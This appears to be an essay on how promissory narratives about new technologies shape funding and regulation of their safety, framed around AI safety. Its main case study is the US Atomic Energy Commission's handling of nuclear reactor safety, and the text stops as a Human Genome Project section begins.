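# How Promises About Transformative Technology Shape Investment in AI Safety

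## What a promise about a technology does

A new technology usually costs money for years before it earns any. Its promoters raise that money by describing what the technology will do once it works. They might say that reactors will make electricity cheap, that a map of the genome will lead to cures, or that computers will reason like people. A promissory narrative is a public story of this kind, told to win money, staff, customers or political support before the results exist. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have raised funds on such stories since the 1950s. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do the same today. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

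AI safety is research, testing and oversight meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. It depends on many of the same investors, governments and engineers as AI development, so their hopes for the technology affect how much money and attention they give to its dangers. It is not obvious whether high hopes increase or reduce that support. An investor who expects AI to remake the economy may see safety work as a delay, while a minister who expects the same may conclude that such a powerful technology needs oversight.

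The sociology of expectations, which has studied comparable questions in older fields, examines how claims about a technology's future change what people do now. Its researchers look at the future instead of into it, as Brown and Michael (2003) put it in *A Sociology of Expectations*, and ask how people use claims about the future to raise resources and coordinate their work. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) later introduced the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Researchers from sociology, economics and innovation studies had formed a network around the subject in 2002. They wrote in the Expectations Network's *About the network* that early hypes are often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Hype here means expectations raised well above what the evidence at the time supports, whether or not the promise later comes true.

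### How a promise becomes a requirement

Nobody has to act on a promise about a technology when it is first made, but some promises become obligations with budgets and deadlines. The central claim of Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), is that promises turn into requirements in this way. Van Lente and Arie Rip traced the process through the rise of membrane technology in a 1998 article.

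Membranes are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. Engineers had long used them for separate jobs, such as taking salt out of seawater and cleaning the blood of kidney patients. The sequence begins when somebody groups these uses together as "membrane technology" and claims that this promising field will separate liquids and gases with much less energy than distillation. Other people then have to take a position. A chemical company must invest or justify staying out. A ministry must ask whether the country is falling behind, and a university group that works on polymers may start to describe its existing work as membrane research. Even people who doubt the claim treat membrane technology as an existing field when they respond to it.

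The promise then becomes an agenda. The Dutch government paid for a national programme of membrane research in the 1980s, and a programme needs a list of goals. The loose promise of cheap separation turns into specifications for how much liquid a membrane must filter per hour, how pure the result must be, and how many months the membrane must last before it clogs. By this stage, researchers have staked their careers on the field and officials have defended its budget, so neither can simply drop the subject when a target is missed.

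Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the sequence as a repeating cycle. A vague picture of a possible world leads people to name specific functions, and those functions mark out a protected space of funding and projects. The gap between promise and achievement may shrink with each round, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

The effort needed to sustain a promise also helps explain why some promises collapse abruptly. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, follows van Lente in arguing that as doubts grow, advocates have to promote the technology harder, until they can no longer keep it up. Supporters then scatter to newer fields and look for somebody to blame.

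Support for safety work depends heavily on what promoters promise when the agenda forms. Promising a safe technology can make safety a requirement that people are answerable for. If promoters promise only power or speed, nobody is obliged to deliver safety, and safety researchers have to argue for money that others have already assigned. This is an inference from van Lente and Rip's account and needs testing. Their account is also biased toward promises that were taken up, because their case, membrane technology, did become a field, and promises that nobody took up leave few documents behind. They therefore explain how a promise binds people better than how often it does.

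### Who is certain

How firmly people believe a promise about a technology tends to vary with their distance from the research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern in the history of American nuclear missiles. Engineers who worked on guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind an accuracy figure, while people who relied on the figure without having produced it were more confident. Supporters of bomber aircraft, who wanted the money spent on bombers, had the gravest doubts. Barry Goldwater, a long-standing sceptic of missiles, made their accuracy an issue in the 1964 presidential campaign. Uncertainty is high among people closest to the research, dips as distance increases, and rises again among those furthest away. The dip is called the "certainty trough" and is the subject of MacKenzie's 1998 essay *The Certainty Trough*.

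Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed British researchers, surgeons and regulators, held focus groups and read two decades of documents. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer had raised hopes that pigs with some human immune markers could supply organs, and one company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers thought a pig organ would behave like a human one once they overcame the first, violent form of rejection, but they then ran into further immune barriers. By the time of the interviews, everyone agreed that the early expectations had been naive.

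They disagreed about whether the lesson applied to the next promising field, embryonic stem cells. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls" and attributed the optimism to the search for money: "the pressure is to hype". A kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles because putting a pig's kidney into a person had been "an unnatural thing to do". Brown and Michael attribute the difference to how close people were to primary research. Those closest to it expected the new field to disappoint as the old one had, while those further away treated the old field as a failure and the new one as an exception.

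The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of a few quoted interviews and nobody measured anyone's certainty. The surgeon had also done immunological work on xenotransplantation, so he counts as distant only from stem cell research. Still, Brown and Michael amend MacKenzie's account in a way that matters a great deal for AI. They add that scientists who start companies have two roles. In the laboratory they know what might go wrong, and in front of investors they speak with a user's certainty, without necessarily feeling any contradiction. Founders have an incentive to sound confident because they gain at once when the share price rises, while investors, patients and the public bear most of the harm from a later failure. Brown gives the example of deCODE, a company set up to exploit Iceland's genetic records. With their government's encouragement, many Icelanders put large sums into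 its shares, which fell to less than a tenth of their original value after the company listed.

Somebody who warns of danger therefore has to persuade ministers and fund managers who mostly sit in the trough, and they are hard to persuade. They hear insiders at their most confident, and they can discount outsiders as promoting a rival programme or pressing a moral objection. Doubts inside the laboratory may never reach them. Brown and Michael find that the trough narrows as problems come to light and fewer people remain certain, but by then much of the money has been spent.

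### How promises organise policy

The accounts so far concern groups of researchers and their backers. Joly (2010) argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that in fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, promising has become a regime, a stable set of formal and informal rules for how societies choose and pay for technologies. Under these rules, a promise succeeds if it has both legitimacy and credibility. It gains legitimacy by tying the technology to a problem that people already regard as urgent. Its credibility comes from the support of specialists, the promoter's past record and allies, and often from presenting progress as a law of nature. The usual example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which people speak of as inevitable even though engineers and companies worked to keep it true.

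Joly's clearest example of legitimacy is a speech from December 2004, in which the American Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology told a conference that trying to halt progress in nanotechnology would be unethical because it might feed the hungry, restore sight and extend life. People who argue this way treat the promised benefits as if they already existed, and expect anyone who asks for a delay to answer for the people it would supposedly harm. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, similarly observe that promises help make a new technology seem necessary.

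Several features of the regime bear on safety. Promoters ask to work with little interference and expect the public to be satisfied customers. Governments are supposed to protect the public but often become promoters themselves, which leaves it unclear who will act when concerns arise. Promoters also tend to describe the same technology in two ways. They tell investors and patent offices that it is a radical break, but they tell worried citizens that it is nothing unusual, since farmers have always altered plants and engineers have always made things smaller. Citizens who hear both descriptions have good reason to doubt them, and regulators who accept the reassuring one have little reason to write new rules.

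Early choices also close off others. Joly cites research on farming, where transgenic crops drew support while agro-ecological methods that might have brought wide benefits lost their chance to develop. Safety research could suffer similarly if a field settles on one design before anyone has compared the alternatives, though Joly does not argue this.

### Analyst firms and the hype cycle

Some companies sell promises about other people's technologies. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call them promissory organisations, intermediaries that produce, package and sell knowledge about the future. Industry analysts in information technology are the main example. A company choosing software may pay for an analyst's forecast of which products will succeed before anyone can check it. The company's choice then helps determine which products succeed.

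Gartner, the best known of these firms, also sells the most popular theory of hype, the hype cycle, which it introduced in 1995. The hype cycle is a curve of expectations over time. After some event draws attention to a technology, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough). They recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off once it is in ordinary use. Companies use the curve to decide when to invest.

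The evidence does not support treating the curve as a general law, so officials cannot count on being able to wait for the peak to pass and then regulate what remains. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert reviewed the academic research on the model in 2016 and found contradictory results, with only some technologies roughly following the expected path. Borup and Konrad had earlier reported cycles of hype and disappointment in information technology and biotechnology, but stressed that expectations behave differently in different fields, for reasons researchers did not yet understand well. Energy, for instance, has permanent forecasting offices and long-established institutions, while nanotechnology was a new label for work already under way in physics and chemistry.

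The history of biomass gasification, which turns plant matter into fuel gas, shows how the model can mislead. The technology has attracted interest since the late 1970s. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) traces two cycles of hype and disappointment, as well as a period of more gradual, contested development. Expectations responded mainly to changes in context, and much less to technical progress or earlier expectations, so the second boom was not a sign that the technology had matured.

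Brown and Michael point out that it is circular to infer from high hopes that a technology is young, and then explain the high hopes by its youth. The hype cycle makes this error easy, because analysts place a technology on the curve partly by looking at how excited people are. Joly objects to the hype cycle because, if disappointment is simply a stage that every technology goes through, nobody has to answer for having promised too much.

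### Three outcomes, and how to measure one of them

What a promise does to safety work shows up in three places: money for safety, regulatory attention, and the credibility of risk claims.

Regulatory attention means officials using their legal powers to address the technology's dangers, such as by writing rules, hiring inspectors and demanding test results. Promises can affect it even without lobbying. Most regulators weigh risks against expected benefits, as Brown notes, so an inflated benefit makes a given risk look more acceptable. During the 1990s, British rules allowed xenotransplantation experiments on primates that ranked among the most severe permitted by law. A member of the body that oversaw the field later said people had often underplayed the harm to the animals and that "the potential benefits are grossly overestimated".

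A risk claim is credible if the people who could act on it believe it. A promise can damage that credibility, as it did in a French dispute that Joly describes. Opponents of genetically modified crops objected to a maize plant engineered to produce an enzyme for treating cystic fibrosis, and their critics accused them of keeping medicine from sick children. The accusation worked even though it didn't address the risk of pollen contamination. It later emerged that this risk deserved serious consideration and that the enzyme could be made in other ways.

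Money looks like the easiest of the three to measure. The safety share is safety spending divided by total spending on the technology over the same period, with the categories stated. The result depends mostly on which categories count as safety. For example, a hypothetical AI company might spend $1,000 million in a year, including $500 million on research and development. Of that research budget, $10 million goes to methods for keeping AI systems under human control, $15 million to tests for dangerous abilities, and $50 million to training models to follow instructions. The company spends another $25 million, outside the research budget, on blocking misuse by customers.

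| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Control research ($10 million) | All spending ($1,000 million) | 1% |
| Control research and tests ($25 million) | All spending ($1,000 million) | 2.5% |
| All four items ($100 million) | All spending ($1,000 million) | 10% |
| Control research, tests and instruction training ($75 million) | Research and development ($500 million) | 15% |

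The company could report 15 per cent and a critic 1 per cent without either making an arithmetical mistake. Most of the gap comes from instruction training. A model that does what its users ask is safer in some respects and also sells better, so people can reasonably disagree about whether to count this training as safety work.

The share and the sum can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that in the following year the company doubles its spending on control research to $20 million while its total spending rises to $4,000 million. The share then falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The extra money buys more researchers and experiments, but the falling share is worrying if the work needed to make a system safe grows with the system.

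### Rival predictions

The ideas above lead to conflicting expectations about what a boom does to safety.

One view is that promises draw resources away from safety work because urgency makes caution harder to justify, performance targets fill the agenda, and inflated benefits appear to outweigh known risks. Brown describes a British white paper on genetics that promised £10 million over three years to revive gene therapy research. It appeared about six months after gene therapy trials were suspended following the discovery that two patients in a French study had developed leukaemia. Critics complained that the plan was too optimistic and distracted from basic health services. If this view is right, we should expect safety's share of investment to fall as expectations rise, regulators to hold back, and promoters to treat warnings as obstacles.

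Promises may also bring in money for safety work. Large claims raise fears, and promoters who remember earlier public revolts may fund research on risks to prevent another. Joly notes that in both the United States and Europe the promotion of nanotechnology came with attention to its ethical, legal and social aspects. Funders may even require a set-aside, a fixed part of a research budget reserved for studying risks or social effects. If so, safety funding should rise as the promise grows, at least in absolute terms, and should be vulnerable when the promise loses its appeal. The money may also go to the wrong risks. Joly argues that extravagant promises provoke equally extravagant fears, and cites "grey goo", the idea of tiny self-copying machines that consume the world, which drew public attention to nanotechnology but had little connection with what laboratories were doing.

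These two predictions are compatible if one is about the amount invested in safety and the other is about safety's share of total investment. Anyone who claims that a boom was good or bad for safety therefore needs to say which they mean.

The remaining prediction is that a failed promise discredits safety work along with everything else. There is decent evidence that failure damages trust in promoters. People with Parkinson's disease who took part in a discussion with Brown and Michael followed medical news closely and had learned to expect each breakthrough to vanish. In xenotransplantation, the drug company Novartis abruptly withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading British firm, as leaked reports alleged that negative findings had been concealed. But distrust of promoters need not extend to people who warn about a technology. A critic who said all along that the technology would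 not work should gain credit when it fails, while one who warned of what would happen if it worked risks being discredited, because that warning relied on the same forecast as the sales pitch. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so helps to spread them. If the promise does come true, such a critic will look prescient.

### What a historical case can show about cause

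Nuclear power, the Human Genome Project, nanotechnology and earlier AI booms can test these predictions only in limited ways. One heavily promoted technology with generous, independent safety research would be enough to show that promises do not always leave safety research underfunded. A single case can also show that a mechanism operated. For example, if meeting minutes record that an official refused a safety budget because it would slow a promised programme, the promise was at least one of the reasons given.

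No case shows what would have happened without the promise. There was no second nuclear industry, developed without grand claims, to compare with the first. Something else may also have caused both the hope and the spending. The biomass study found that expectations in that field moved mostly with outside events. A rise in the price of oil, for example, could raise both hopes for a fuel and funding for research on its hazards in the same year, without either causing the other. Accidents, wars and elections make the promise's effect even harder to isolate. Nor can anyone calculate how often a boom harms safety work from three or four famous technologies.

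Brown and Michael remark that people tend to revise their earlier expectations to fit what happened, and to forget how uncertain the outcome once looked. A budget or a letter from the time is therefore better evidence of those expectations than a memoir, although the people who wrote them had their own reasons to exaggerate.

The older technologies also differ from AI in who paid for them. Governments funded most of the early work on nuclear reactors and most of the public effort to map the genome, while private investors supply much of the money for frontier AI labs. A legislature can reserve part of a grant for safety and require recipients to report how they spent it. An investor in a frontier lab can ask for the same thing, but must want it and accept that a competitor may spend the same amount on something else.

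## Nuclear power: one agency to promote it and to regulate it

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both developing nuclear power and keeping it safe from 1954 until Congress abolished the agency in 1974. It paid for reactor research, encouraged companies to build nuclear plants, and decided which plants could run. Its records show in unusual detail what officials do when a safety finding threatens a promise about the technology.

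### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, made the most famous promise about nuclear power in a 1954 speech to science writers. He predicted that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. Critics have quoted the phrase ever since as proof that the industry oversold itself. The industry's defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the AEC was then studying in secret. Commercial reactors instead use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms.

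In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock weighs the two readings and finds no evidence in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion. Staff suggestions for the speech dealt with the civilian fission programme. A few days later, radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, and he said that the day of unmetered power might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

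The power companies never made this promise, and they disliked it. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself. But a milder version of the promise lasted. In 1971 Glenn Seaborg, by then the AEC's chairman, and the writer William Corliss predicted that nuclear power would soon be "so cheap and so abundant" that it would speed the development of poor countries. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) quotes them as typical of the technology's supporters. Walker often judges the AEC harshly, even though he was the official historian of the agency that took over its regulatory work.

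According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the government was in a hurry to develop nuclear power mainly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build plants first. Cheap electricity was a lesser reason, since forecasts in the early 1950s showed no immediate need for nuclear plants. In 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift towards it.

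### The dual mandate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies and gave the AEC three duties: to continue making weapons, to encourage the commercial use of nuclear power, and to protect the public from the hazards of that use. Officials saw that one bad accident could ruin the industry, but they also worried about regulating it too heavily. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

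The AEC licensed plants in two steps. A company first needed a permit to build the plant, then a licence to operate it, which the AEC granted once the plant was built and the company had satisfied it about safety. Engineers did not yet know enough to settle every question in advance, so the AEC let construction start while some remained open. As a result, the company had already spent most of the money for the plant by the time the AEC decided whether to license its operation.

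The AEC's duties to promote and to regulate nuclear power conflicted in a 1956 case. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and engineers knew much less about it than about light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it lacked the information to confirm that the plant could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, a congressman complained about slow progress to Strauss, who answered that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. It then granted the permit by three votes to one.

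Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would ordinarily be satisfied about safety before issuing one, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". This is direct evidence that the AEC accepted less proof of safety than usual for the sake of a promised programme, although it required the company to resolve the doubts before operating the reactor.

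Congress was inconsistent too. Representative Chet Holifield sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. He accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner", but in the same year he sponsored a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants as fast as possible. The committee's staff considered splitting promotion and regulation between separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people.

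### The worst case, and who would pay for it

Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, more than any other American industry could obtain. Reactor builders thought this was far too little. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant under construction unless the government provided more cover.

Before acting, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report usually known as WASH-740. They assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, small by later standards, and a large release of radioactivity in very unfavourable conditions. They estimated that such an accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. They guessed that its probability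 was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and stressed that nobody had enough operating experience to make a better estimate.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of private insurance and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Victims with claims beyond that would have to ask Congress for more. The cap was about 8 per cent of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate for property damage alone. Senator Clinton Anderson settled on $500 million because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check", not because of any calculation of risk. Walker finds that WASH-740 had only a slight effect on the debate.

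The Act subsidised the industry, but it also improved regulation. Anderson attached amendments that gave the advisory committee permanent legal status, made its reports on reactor applications public, and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to avoid endangering the insurance. The industry could not grow without help from Congress, so Congress could ask for these changes in return.

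The insurance programme covered only plants licensed in its first ten years, so in 1964 the AEC began to prepare for an extension. Holifield casually asked whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study, and it agreed. Some officials hoped for better results because engineers had learned a great deal since 1957. But reactors had become larger, and the Brookhaven team again assumed that the safety systems would fail.

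| | 1957 study | Update of 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor size (electrical) | 100–200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths, worst case | 3,400 | 45,000 (an early estimate, which Brookhaven dropped) |
| Damage, worst case | $7 billion | $17 billion |

The AEC hoped that a very low probability of catastrophe would make these numbers less alarming. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The firm could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. At that rate, a hundred reactors would together have a catastrophe every five years on average. The firm believed that the real risk was lower, but there was too little operating experience to prove it. Even if the true chance were one in 500, there would be a 5 per cent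 probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe.

Both of the AEC's options had drawbacks. If it published the worst case, opponents would use it. If it assumed that the safety systems worked, the damage would be so small that Congress might wonder why the industry needed federal insurance. Commissioner John Palfrey pointed out that the AEC would appear to be treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the companies that made and ran the reactors. Palfrey wanted to publish the study, but then gave way. In June 1965 Seaborg told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was even less likely than before, and that the consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimates. He included none of the new figures. When an activist asked Palfrey for the study, he replied that "no new report is in existence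 or contemplated".

Industry representatives had seen the drafts by then and had urged the AEC to keep the results from the public. The AEC also reached an informal truce with the coal industry, which had been asking why such a safe technology needed public insurance. Coal representatives would stop raising concerns about nuclear safety, and the AEC would stop talking about air pollution from coal. The coal industry had its own reasons to voice doubts, like the supporters of bombers who questioned the accuracy of missiles.

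Walker thinks the suppression did little harm to engineering, because the update contained no major new insight into reactor safety. But it compromised the AEC's honesty as a regulator, because the agency had consulted the industry about the study while denying to the public that it existed.

### Larger reactors and less money for light-water safety

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it and win later orders. Westinghouse made similar offers, and utilities ordered 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968. By the time Oyster Creek started running in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, although most operating experience came from plants less than half Oyster Creek's size. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per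 cent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

Larger reactors brought a different kind of risk. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps giving off heat, and if the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers had relied on the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity if that happened. In 1967 a task force concluded that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through. Safety then depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps in water when the normal supply fails. No one had tested such a system in a working reactor that had lost its coolant.

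The AEC planned to do so at its site in Idaho, in a small reactor called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Test. In 1967 its contractor expected to begin tests with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 the estimate had slipped to late 1974.

Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, controlled the research money. The AEC and the Joint Committee both wanted a commercial breeder as soon as possible, because it was expected to provide almost unlimited fuel. The Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes were straining the federal budget, and the Bureau of the Budget would not approve the increases in safety research that the AEC requested. It asked why the research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors it judged safe. Because the AEC had to assure the public that reactors were safe, it was badly placed to argue that it needed more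 research to find out whether they were.

According to Walker, the AEC spent more than $30 million a year on light-water safety research in the mid-1960s and about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971, a fall of roughly a quarter even before inflation. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970. Together, the two programs received about $30 million in 1970, so total safety research may have shrunk much less than light-water research did, depending on how much breeder safety had received earlier. Shaw was moving safety money from the reactors that utilities were buying to a kind that was not yet on the market, a change that would not have shown up in a single total for safety. Calculating safety's share of reactor spending would also require the total that government and industry spent on reactors, which these figures do not include.

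Shaw's choices explain only part of the delay. Phillips Petroleum, the first contractor, managed LOFT badly. In 1967 the AEC sensibly decided to focus the project on emergency cooling, but construction almost stopped for two years while engineers redesigned the equipment. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor, which took time and money. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of LOFT's delays, though they did end or suspend other experiments.

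The reactor manufacturers did not make up the difference. They spent heavily on designing their own safety systems but thought much of the AEC's programme was unnecessary. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on the research, complained that the research focused on accidents with "only a remote probability of occurrence". The advisory committee wanted more research. For years it had asked for work on how to contain a meltdown if emergency cooling failed. Shaw's division ignored similar requests from the AEC's own regulatory staff.

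### The emergency cooling tests and hearings

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

The model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power plant, and it had a single cooling loop while commercial plants had two to four, so water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests showed that the calculations engineers used to predict how emergency cooling would perform had missed something important, but because the model differed so much from a real plant, they did not show that the cooling would fail in one. Around the same time, scientists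 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal tubes around the fuel could become brittle at temperatures well below the 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit that manufacturers considered safe. If the tubes shattered and the core collapsed, water might no longer flow through it.

Stephen Hanauer, an engineer who led the AEC's internal review, soon discovered the effect of the budget cuts. Researchers had taken the test model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people working on the supporting tests were about to lose their jobs. Seaborg appealed to the budget office, which offered another $2 million. A senior AEC official thought the agency needed $30 million or $40 million.

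The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, until two committee members heard about the problem while visiting Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported the tests in May 1971. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which included a 2,300-degree limit on fuel tube temperature. The rules required a few plants to run at reduced power, but Walker concludes that the AEC rushed them out mainly for political reasons, to prevent licensing delays and protect President Nixon's support for the breeder.

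The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had shifted its protests from military technology to nuclear power, called for a halt to new operating licences. The AEC could dismiss such critics as ill-informed, but it had a harder time dismissing its own scientists. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, warned that the temperature limit would not always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. Cottrell was not opposed to nuclear power, and in the 1960s he had complained that the updated Brookhaven study was too pessimistic and would harm the technology's prospects. Some members of Hanauer's group also doubted the computer programs behind the rules.

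MacKenzie's certainty trough partly fits this history. In April 1971, when the test results were already available, Seaborg assured Nixon that the probability of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate", while people closer to the experiments were losing confidence. But the manufacturers, who had designed the cooling systems, were among the most certain. They also had reactors to sell, which suggests that commercial interest can affect certainty more than closeness to the research does.

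Public hearings on the rules began in early 1972 and ran for 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They let critics question the AEC's scientists in public, which the agency had avoided with the Brookhaven update. Walker and Wellock write that the testimony exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts and further damaged the agency's credibility. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one.

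### The split and the Rasmussen study

James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, told industry leaders that they should not expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Critics continued to compare the dual mandate to letting a fox guard a henhouse. The AEC was abolished partly because supporters of nuclear power also wanted a change. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave research and development to one body and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The split ended the dual mandate for reactors, but the arrangement has since reappeared in government bodies that both promote and test AI.

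The NRC inherited a study that the AEC had commissioned in 1972 to estimate the likelihood of a severe accident, which Brookhaven had been unable to do. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that used fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and trace the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. By estimating the probability of each smaller failure, analysts can calculate the chance of an accident that has never happened. The final report, published in October 1975, concluded that nuclear power posed very small risks compared with fires, dam failures, air crashes and other familiar dangers.

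The method has two weaknesses. Analysts can leave out a path to disaster they never thought of, and parts that look independent can fail together. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, both should fail together only once in 10,000, but they will do so more often if they depend on the same cable. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of its reactors. Critics inside and outside the NRC said the Rasmussen study had missed many possible accidents and that its data did not support the reassuring comparisons in its executive summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary, though Walker and Wellock note that others had praised the study as a pioneering effort.

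### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The control room instruments did not clearly show the operators what was happening. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building stayed intact, and fewer than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Careful studies found no increase in cancer over the next two decades that could be attributed to the accident.

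For years the AEC and many of its critics had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident began instead with a small fault that people made worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected and shared the information. Rockwell had been right that the research focused too heavily on one dramatic kind of accident, but the industry had used that argument to resist research and had not looked hard at small failures either.

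The NRC then studied small leaks, operator errors and reports from working plants. It also expanded its research on damaged fuel, escaping radioactivity and hydrogen, which had formed a bubble inside the reactor and caused fears of an explosion. Walker and Wellock describe these programmes but do not give their cost, so the accident clearly increased spending on safety research, but by an unknown amount. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980.

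### Did promotion starve safety?

In some ways the AEC was a demanding regulator. In 1967 it had 25 contractors working on more than 50 safety research projects. It kept reactors out of city centres against the wishes of utilities, rejected coastal sites in California because of earthquake risk, and imposed stricter requirements on the steel vessels that hold reactor cores. Many of the questions critics later asked in public had first come up inside the AEC. Walker rejects the idea that the agency simply did what the industry wanted.

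Defenders of the industry also argue that reactors received more safety analysis than most other technologies of the time. This is plausible, given the advisory committee, the detailed licensing reviews and the Rasmussen study, but establishing it would require comparable records from chemical plants, dams and aircraft. More analysis than most is also a low standard for reactors, because the government itself estimated that one accident could kill thousands of people.

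The word "starved" therefore fits the light-water experiments that Shaw's division cut, but it is too strong for safety work as a whole. Promotion did its clearest damage by putting construction ahead of evidence and giving officials a reason to hide bad news. The 68 reactors that utilities ordered from 1966 to 1968 all depended on emergency cooling, yet in 1970 the AEC did not expect to test emergency cooling in a nuclear core for another four years.

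## The Human Genome Project: a fixed share for ethics

The Atomic Energy Commission had to ask for safety research money every year, and officials could cut it or move it to another kind of reactor. The American leaders of the Human Genome Project instead reserved a fixed share of their budget for studying the problems their research might cause.

The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to map and sequence human DNA. Its American sponsors were the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Department of Energy, which wanted better ways to measure the effects of radiation on the body. Planners expected the work to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. Supporters said it would transform the understanding of disease, and some called it biology's "holy grail".

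People worried about how genetic information would be used, not about the physical safety of sequencing. They feared that insurers and employers would turn away anyone with the wrong genes. American states had forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics, and screening for sickle-cell trait in the 1970s had gone badly. People also worried because tests were likely to arrive before treatments. A company may be able to sell a test within a few years of researchers linking a gene to a disease, but a treatment can take decades or never come. In the meantime, people and their insurers can learn of the risk while doctors have little to offer.

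The way the project funded research on privacy, consent and discrimination became a model for other fields, although this research is safety work only in a broad sense and has little in common with testing a cooling system.

### An answer to a reporter

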